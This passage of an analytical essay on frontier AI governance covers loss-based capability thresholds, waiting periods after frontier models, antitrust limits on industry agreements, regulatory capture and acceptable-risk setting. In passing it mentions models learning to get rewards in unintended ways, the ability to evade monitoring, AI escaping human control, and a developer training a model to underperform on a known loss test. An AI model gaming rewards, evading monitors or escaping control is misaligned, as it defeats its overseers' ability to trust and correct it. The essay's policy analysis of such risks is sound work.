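The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast based on recent progress, and Pachocki does not propose it as a cut-off. He writes that he does not know what the new capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet. The milestone is just as unsettled, because developers would need a test of whether a new monitoring method works, and each would have a commercial reason to find that its own method does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the proposal could help fulfil the accord's promise to establish common standards.

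The companies may not have long to fill in the numbers. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer pace, compared with nearly three years at the older one.

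The sevenfold figure is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's own range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is high partly because the earlier pace was low. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would make the trend steeper for a while without a lasting change of pace.

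Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Broad measures of ability, such as Epoch AI's index, show no matching break. On December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. Whatever the cause, a limit on loss could tighten or loosen without a similar change in what models can do.

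### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the models Kaplan compared and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index.

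| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic built the index and has an interest in the outcome, but the gap between o3 and GPT-4o is too large to attribute to the choice of benchmarks.

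Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same loss improved by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading developers, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and the estimate could easily overstate the slowdown, because these companies were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more money and staff into other ways of improving their models.

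Kaplan also warns that companies could move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but under a limit on loss they would want a model that predicts badly in the test and works well everywhere else. Suppose a company trained its model to give one token in a hundred a probability a hundred times too low. The loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, which is most of the distance between 0.76 and 0.70. The company might then undo the damage during reinforcement learning. The test would make the model look weaker than it was, much as Volkswagen's software made cars look cleaner in emissions tests. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody deliberately sabotages the result on a known test set.

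Even an honestly reported loss can be misleading, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper from January 2026, proves that the more accurate model does not always have the lower loss. Suppose two models choose between two possible next words. The first always gives the right word a probability of 51%, so it is never wrong, and its loss is 0.67. The second gives the right word 99% nine times out of ten and 1% the tenth time. It is wrong one time in ten, but its loss is only 0.47.

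Kaplan's last objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. This is plausible, because a model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its trainers did not intend. But the objection is a reason to limit both stages, and Pachocki had already written that the limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements".

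Kaplan's alternative is a set of measures covering overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they give the companies more to disagree about. The companies would have to decide whether crossing any one limit is enough to stop a developer, or whether a good score on monitoring can offset a high score on ability.

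### Why one number would bind companies unequally

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's loss per token lower and would put its models closer to any fixed limit.

In a hypothetical example, two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. One company divides the passage into 125 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 0.80. The other divides it into 150, so its model's loss per token is 0.67. If both companies had agreed to stop when loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop.

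This part of the problem is fairly easy to solve by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to critics that an adjustment would not be hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Ivanov made such an adjustment for the open models. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company seeking a fair common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

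Choosing the test data is harder. OpenAI used its own code, and Anthropic used other data of its own. Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A common test would need text that no company had trained on, which rules out the public internet of a few years ago. Developers are also unlikely to give their private code to competitors. An outside body could keep a secret collection of new text, but it would have to decide how much should be code, mathematics or ordinary prose. A developer whose models specialise in code would look more advanced on a test made mostly of code. Ivanov found that the type of text made little difference to the overall trend for open models, so this problem may be manageable.

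Companies would not need a common scale if each promised to slow the fall in its own models' loss. But a promise based on past progress would favor the company that had recently progressed fastest. If each had to return to its 2022 to 2025 pace, OpenAI would face a much tighter limit than a rival whose loss had fallen steadily throughout.

Secrecy makes a shared limit harder to negotiate. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood. Anthropic had cited a similar concern when it redacted METR's assessment a month before Kaplan's reply. The two loss curves are therefore a real concession, but a company can release such curves without explaining how it achieved the result.

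### Fourteen days or ninety

A limit on how developers use a model would avoid much of this measurement. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that limits on finished models are a poor way to slow development, because companies keep discovering better algorithms while they wait and can make a sudden leap when the limit ends. He preferred limits on computing power or a delay before companies put a new model to use.

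Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has adopted a short delay of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes speed limits on self-improving AI one of five principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

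If a new generation of models arrives every 20 weeks, a 14-day wait takes up a tenth of that time and a 90-day wait takes up almost two-thirds. If AI doubled the pace to one generation every 10 weeks, a 90-day wait would last longer than the gap between generations. A fixed wait therefore slows development more as the pace increases, but a two-week wait would still leave most of the time between generations free.

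Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations, though he thinks there may be fewer. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days, and six waits of 90 days would delay it by about a year and a half. Both figures overstate the delay, because staff and older models could continue the research during each wait. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do.

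The gap between 14 and 90 days comes from competition. Häggström reports that Amodei wants the longer wait but will not adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. A company that waited alone could lose customers, staff and influence over the industry. Amodei also argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

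Häggström's principle is most persuasive if a delay by one company also delays the danger. If rivals take the lead, the danger may be delayed very little. But Amodei's own theory of a "race to the top" holds that a leading company can get others to copy good practices, so he has some reason to expect that a longer unilateral wait would influence them. The 14 days are best read as the delay Anthropic is willing to accept alone, not as an estimate of how long people need to check a new model.

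### Agreements without an enforcer

If the companies did agree on a number, each would have to trust the others to keep to it. Developers measure loss on unreleased models internally, and rivals might learn of a breach only months later, when the model came out. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, could report a breach sooner, but they cannot halt a training run. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord encourages other companies to do so.

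California could penalise a large developer for ignoring a shared limit that the developer had written into its safety framework, but the penalties are small and the developer could change the framework. Developers could also sign a contract with much larger penalties, but a court would enforce the contract only if it was legal.

In the US, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. A promise among developers to hold back better models could look like such an agreement, since customers would get weaker products than under free competition. The companies would reply that they had agreed on a safety standard, and courts often judge standards more leniently by weighing their effects on competition.

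Safety is not a complete defence, though. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify their ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A developer that argued for slowing down because the race is dangerous would be making a rather similar claim.

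There are good reasons for this suspicion besides the 1969 lawsuit against American carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise use a common limit to save money on training or to give lagging companies time to catch up, while presenting the limit as a sacrifice for safety.

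Antitrust law gives a company more room to act alone than to coordinate with its rivals. Anthropic can decide to wait 14 days, and OpenAI can set its own limit on loss. The legal risk grows when each company makes its promise depend on the others', or when they privately exchange plans for future models. But competition keeps unilateral promises small. White House support for an agreement does not by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could impose the limit directly so that the companies would not need to agree on one. Rivals may lawfully lobby together for such a law, and a waiting period set by statute would also give Amodei the guarantee he wants from his American competitors.

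## Would a public threshold-setter be captured by the industry?

A legislature or an agency could impose the limit that competing developers struggle to agree on, but the developers might then gain control over whoever sets it. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit.

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, reasoned that governments, unlike companies, have the power to coerce. An industry could ask the government for cash, but new companies would enter the market to share it, so established companies prefer rules that keep newcomers out. When he wrote, for example, the US airline regulator had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely stop such rules because they elect representatives to decide many issues and cannot vote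 on each rule.

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be lower where railway journeys were short, where trucks competed most with trains. This fits the idea that railways influenced the limits, but it doesn't show what the railways did. An admiring article in ProMarket, published by the Chicago research centre named after him, still says that he "overclaims".

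Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always finds some. They propose a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

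They accept that the test will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are the more common error.

The European conformity factor, which let diesel cars exceed their emission limit on the road, comes closest to meeting the test for capture. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that laws can serve as a measure of the public interest. The factor more than doubled the legal limit, and only part of the increase was to allow for measurement error. Carmakers had lobbied for a looser rule, but several governments wanted one too. How much of the change the carmakers caused is therefore uncertain, though they plausibly caused an appreciable part.

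The accuracy bounds for glucose monitors don't meet the second part of the test for capture. The FDA based them on Dexcom's product, but there is no sign that they are looser than patients need. They also gave Dexcom's rivals an easier route to market, which is the opposite of what Stigler would predict.

IEEE 2846, the automated-driving standard that sets no numerical values, fails the second and third parts of the test for capture. The companies in the working group had a motive to leave the values out, but that does not show that they pushed to do so. There was also no stricter rule for the group to weaken.

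### How much capture is too much

Stigler's followers often concluded that governments should abolish captured regulation. Carpenter and Moss instead distinguish "weak" capture, which makes a rule less useful, from "strong" capture, which makes it worse than having no rule. Europe's road test is probably an example of weak capture, because even with the looser factor it caught cars that the laboratory test missed.

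Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's closing chapter, express this as a sum. A captured rule is still worth having if

B − K − C ≥ η

where B is the rule's benefit, K is its cost, C is the loss from capture, and η is the value the rule must reach to be preferable to the alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public threshold for frontier AI has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 30, for a net benefit of 70. If the alternative is no threshold, which is worth 0, capture could destroy up to 70 before the public threshold stopped being worthwhile. But developers already have their own thresholds. If those are worth 20, capture could destroy only 50.

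AI companies would gain even more from a weak federal threshold if it replaced stricter state laws. Carpenter and Moss describe this kind of replacement as a favourite method of deregulation under President George W. Bush. They call the weakening of rules by industry "corrosive capture", and think it is now more common than using rules to exclude competitors.

### How developers influence AI rules

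Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for both kinds of capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, four of them in Europe, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

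| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and providing computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |

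The industry's power to set the agenda matters most for thresholds. Some interviewees feared that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's first framework would determine what regulators asked for. This later happened in California, where SB 53 made large developers' own frameworks binding. How much uplift an AI model is allowed to provide is a technical detail, and a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about such details because they have far more data than officials do.

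Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The sample was small, and the interviews came before any of the state laws on frontier AI, but the interviewees had watched the lobbying closely.

Companies have spent much more since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before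 the midterm elections. Some of these groups do not disclose their donors. The totals don't measure support for a single position, though, since some of the companies favour more oversight, according to POGO.

Staff moves from government to industry are harder to count. Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed to Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. An aide to the US Senate majority leader left for Microsoft. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered, but several expected more of them once regulators had real power over companies.

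In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate influence, and found 249 instances. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing laws. The paper is a useful catalogue of tactics, but news coverage of a tactic does not show that the tactic changed a rule.

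Companies may have less influence through formal channels. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone, but private meetings leave no comparable record.

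#### The EU Code and the state laws

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is the best-documented case of privileged industry access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU used a code because its formal standards process was too slow for the AI Act's deadlines. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could comment. But the European Commission also invited the companies that would be bound by the Code to separate workshops with these experts. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

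Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that this access weakened the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The groups also complained to the EU's ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

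There is some evidence of a shift away from the public interest, if the AI Act is the measure of that interest. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act complained in March 2025 that drafts of the code of practice were watering the act down (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports their letter). One of them, Brando Benifei, said developers had "obtained important concessions" in the final text. However, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* also reports his view that Parliament's negotiators had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright.

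The companies clearly tried to weaken the Code and probably succeeded in part, but that does not show that they caused the rule letting each developer write its own risk tiers. The drafters might have chosen that rule anyway, because nobody had a well-supported number to use instead. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* has a similar problem. It compares the Commission's later proposals to loosen digital rules, including those for AI, with what technology companies had lobbied for. A close match would be consistent with capture, but the Commission could have reached the same position for its own reasons.

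Late changes to California's SB 53 weakened the bill. Dropping the audits and cutting the penalty helped the largest developers, while raising the revenue threshold helped only smaller ones. Whether this was capture depends on whether the earlier draft served the public interest better than the law that passed.

### Judges in their own cause

A developer that sets its own thresholds can serve its commercial interests without having to capture a public threshold-setter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuinely concerned about AI, but thinks this concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in the company's way.

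Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, as governments place supervisors inside some banks. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires it, whereas Anthropic would be admitting evaluators voluntarily. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator paid a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for a job there, while one paid the same will probably depend on people who have invested in Anthropic. This worry has some support, since a member of METR's review team received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down.

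Developers have not always judged in their own favour, as OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra and Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold show. But they have kept more freedom to decide what happens after a judgement. OpenAI, for example, continued some work on Astra after the rating.

The conflict of interest would matter even if every decision so far had been sound. Even an honest judge should not hear a case involving a company in which they own shares, because the losing side would have no good reason to trust the verdict. The public likewise has no good reason to trust a developer's decision about how much risk other people should bear.

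### Rules that burden rivals

The opposite charge is that leading developers want public thresholds because most of the burden would fall on their rivals. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a legal power to block or reverse the release of dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf made that accusation in September, arguing that Amodei wants governments to make every developer adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

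Karpf's answer is tougher public enforcement, but others conclude that governments should do less. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, partly because AI companies could come to dominate it. It also expects pressure from groups that AI threatens economically, such as lawyers and teachers. Those groups would have little interest in a threshold for biological weapons, so a regulator with a narrow remit would face less of this pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise will seek it from the dominant companies.

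OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code. Both companies should have welcomed these measures if public thresholds mainly protected established companies. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove a proposed state agency from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. It said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 the following year. The endorsement is weak evidence of public spirit, because SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing.

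Amodei's proposals would affect Anthropic in different ways. A requirement to admit evaluators would burden it less than its rivals, because it has already begun to admit them. A legal waiting period after each model that advances the frontier would mainly affect whichever company was ahead, which in Karpf's view is Anthropic. A power to block releases could hurt any developer, including Anthropic, which the Commerce Department forced to withdraw its two most advanced models in the same month as Amodei's essay.

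Such rules would probably hurt large rivals that publish their models' weights more than small start-ups. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, so a threshold that requires lasting safeguards could rule out a competitor's entire business model. Start-ups would be less affected because the state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and few start-ups can afford a frontier training run anyway. The threshold might still be justified, but legislators should ask for evidence of the danger from someone other than the companies that would gain.

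So far, companies have put more visible effort into weakening AI rules than into using them against newcomers. Capture is therefore more likely to produce thresholds that are too loose than thresholds that keep newcomers out.

### What makes a number harder to capture

Lobbying is easier to see if an agency publishes the risk it will tolerate, the number of attacks it expects and the uplift limit it derives from them. A developer that wants a looser threshold must then openly dispute one of those figures. If the agency publishes only the uplift limit, officials can change an assumption without anyone noticing. Vague wording is worse, because officials can interpret a word like "meaningful" more generously in each case without changing the rule.

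Open data lets outsiders check the figures, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is secret or dangerous to publish. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty showing that, in complex fields, even officials who sincerely pursue the public interest may favour an industry because they depend on it for information. Dividing the job among several agencies is a common defence against capture, but here it could spread scarce experts too thinly. McCarty instead recommends giving officials training and careers that do not depend on the industry. For AI, that would mean government testers who can examine models themselves.

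Academic advisers can help too, if they disclose their interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Meta.

A recorded vote shows who is responsible for a threshold. The UN kept a public record of who proposed what for its lane-keeping rules, but the AI Office's private talks with developers leave no such record. Writing a threshold into a statute protects officials from companies seeking exceptions, as Senator Baker hoped in 1970, although companies can still lobby the legislature before the statute passes, as they did in California.

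The contrast between the FDA and Europe's notified bodies suggests that industry funding does less harm when companies cannot choose their reviewer. Companies cannot choose their reviewer under New York's new AI office, but they can choose their auditors in Illinois. Even an office with secure funding can lose its best staff to the companies they oversee if those companies pay more.

Outsiders also need a way to challenge a threshold, not just comment on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Courts can force an agency to defend its evidence, but only after it has acted and only if someone has the right to sue. American carmakers had that right in 1973, when they thought the EPA was too strict, but Paris, Brussels and Madrid turned out not to have it when they thought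 Europe's rule was too loose. If developers can sue over a strict AI threshold but nobody can sue over a lax one, an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits will choose the lax one.

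## Which part of the decision needs experts, and which part needs public authority?

One response to the danger of capture is to divide the decision so that nobody controls all of it. A public body would decide how much risk people should have to bear, and experts would work out which test results show that a model exceeds that limit.

The case for this division is that expertise gives authority only over facts. A virologist may know better than anyone how much a model would help a novice grow a virus. But that knowledge doesn't settle how many deaths are worth risking for faster medical research or cheaper software, and the people who would bear the risk cannot vote the virologist out. Legislators answer to voters, but most legislators could not tell whether a laboratory score shows a dangerous ability.

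The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and recommends ways to close each one. It would give the government the final say on safeguards as well as on which risks are tolerable.

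Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and steering the technology towards good uses. None of them covers how much risk is acceptable or who decides. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he also read from a letter by the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's testing body. In the passages he read, the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said this remained "highly uncertain". Experts should provide forecasts like this, with the uncertainty stated, but ministers have not yet set the level of risk they would accept.

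### How safe is safe enough?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a method that would have made the value judgement a technical one. He assumed that society had already found roughly acceptable levels of risk by trial and error, so analysts could infer them from accident statistics. His paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits for activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity. Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling an activity's benefit could make eight times the risk acceptable.

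Victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI, so Starr's stricter standard for involuntary risks would apply to them. If Starr's method worked, experts could calculate that standard and nobody would have to vote on it.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two colleagues rejected the inference that people find a danger acceptable because they put up with it. People may not know about the danger or may have no alternative. Three years earlier, Fischhoff and others had asked people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many of them were too dangerous as they were.

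The 1981 book's other main argument is that people choose between options, and risk is only one feature of an option. A driver might accept a car with a certain risk of a fatal crash until someone sells an equally good car with half that risk. To choose a limit for AI, legislators would need to know what the safeguards cost, how long they would delay a model, and what benefits people would lose in the meantime. Experts have to estimate all of these, so a legislature cannot settle on a tolerance before consulting them.

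#### One in 10,000 and one in a million

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) nevertheless set numerical limits in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B, recommended that it publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of workers faced, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It set a lower limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, because others impose the risk on them for society's benefit. This lower limit was also close to the yearly risk of dying on British roads.

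HSE called a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 "broadly acceptable" because it adds so little to the other risks people face. Between the two figures, a company must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The comparisons came from statistics, but no statistic shows that the public should have ten times as much protection as workers, rather than five or a hundred times. HSE made that judgement, invited comments on it and published a revised version in 1992. An agency that explains its decisions openly can therefore exercise public authority without a vote in parliament.

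The British limits don't transfer directly to AI, because they protect the individuals most at risk from a particular plant. Few people live beside a nuclear power station, but a pandemic could reach everyone. If all 69 million people in the UK faced a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, about 6,900 would die in an average year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level would mean about 69 deaths a year.

HSE's 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets a separate limit for large accidents, treating one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of casualties to define a catastrophe but gives no frequency. The British figure applies to a single industrial site, so a legislature that borrowed it would have to decide whether to apply it to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies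 each ran a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, their combined risk would be about 1 in 500 a year.

### Value judgements inside the tests

Specialists from nuclear power and aviation met AI developers and officials at the Paris AI summit in 2025 to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD, participants accepted that thresholds are full of value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. They also struggled with how to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability.

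Value judgements enter this translation even when technical staff do all of it. For example, choosing which attackers to study means deciding which misuse counts. A tester who studies only untrained attackers will report less danger than one who also studies biology graduates, and both reports can be accurate.

Deciding how sure to be is less obviously a value judgement, but the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that it is one. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

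Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to someone else. On this view, AI testers would report, say, a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, instead of declaring the model safe or unsafe.

A public body could turn such a report into a decision with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of needlessly restricting a harmless one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × M, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Restriction is the better choice when

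p > D / (D + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, the deciding body should restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit falls to 0.1%. A laboratory that clears every model below 5% has therefore implicitly chosen a ratio of only 19 to 1. For a possible pandemic, many voters would probably choose a much higher ratio.

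Jeffrey's proposal relieves scientists of one large value judgement but leaves them with others. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted that 10% is the right figure. AI testers have to reach such a figure from small trials and expert opinion, and decide how long to keep trying to draw out an ability before concluding that the model lacks it. A public body can't make every such choice, but it can require testers to publish their most important choices and show how the estimated probability would change if they had chosen differently.

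The public body has difficult choices of its own. Koessler and colleagues list three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They also warn that a limit on total harm mainly reflects concern for overall welfare and can leave out fairness. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. A threshold for AI could similarly give extra weight to hospitals, because a cyberattack could do more harm to them than to most businesses.

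### Nuclear regulators had few accidents to count

Road crashes and heart valve complications are common enough for regulators to count. At the Paris meeting, some participants objected that AI is too new and changes too quickly for precise limits, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The nuclear record supports the reply, but it also shows that experts can understate their uncertainty. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its analysts had almost no meltdowns to count, so they traced the sequences of failures that could cause one and combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators. A 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory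 Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

That accident, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima make five major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one every 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the estimated rate. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American designs and most of the meltdowns happened elsewhere.

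In 1986, after public consultation, the commission nevertheless decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. Americans then had a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the plant could add 5 in 10 million. The commission's staff later worked with a technical target of no more than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. The commissioners chose the 0.1%, and engineers worked out what it required of a reactor. Koessler and colleagues recommend the same sequence for AI.

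Unlike AI testers, the engineers had records of pumps and valves failing many times in other plants, so even an unfamiliar accident involved kinds of failure they had seen before. Some stages of a cyberattack have a comparable record, but the stages of a sophisticated biological attack do not. Attackers also adapt and may look for a route that testers have ignored, whereas a valve doesn't become more likely to fail because an analyst has overlooked it. A public body can still choose a limit on AI risk without accident data, but it should expect much larger errors than the engineers faced when experts convert that limit into a test score.

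### What 166 experts thought

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
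|---|---|
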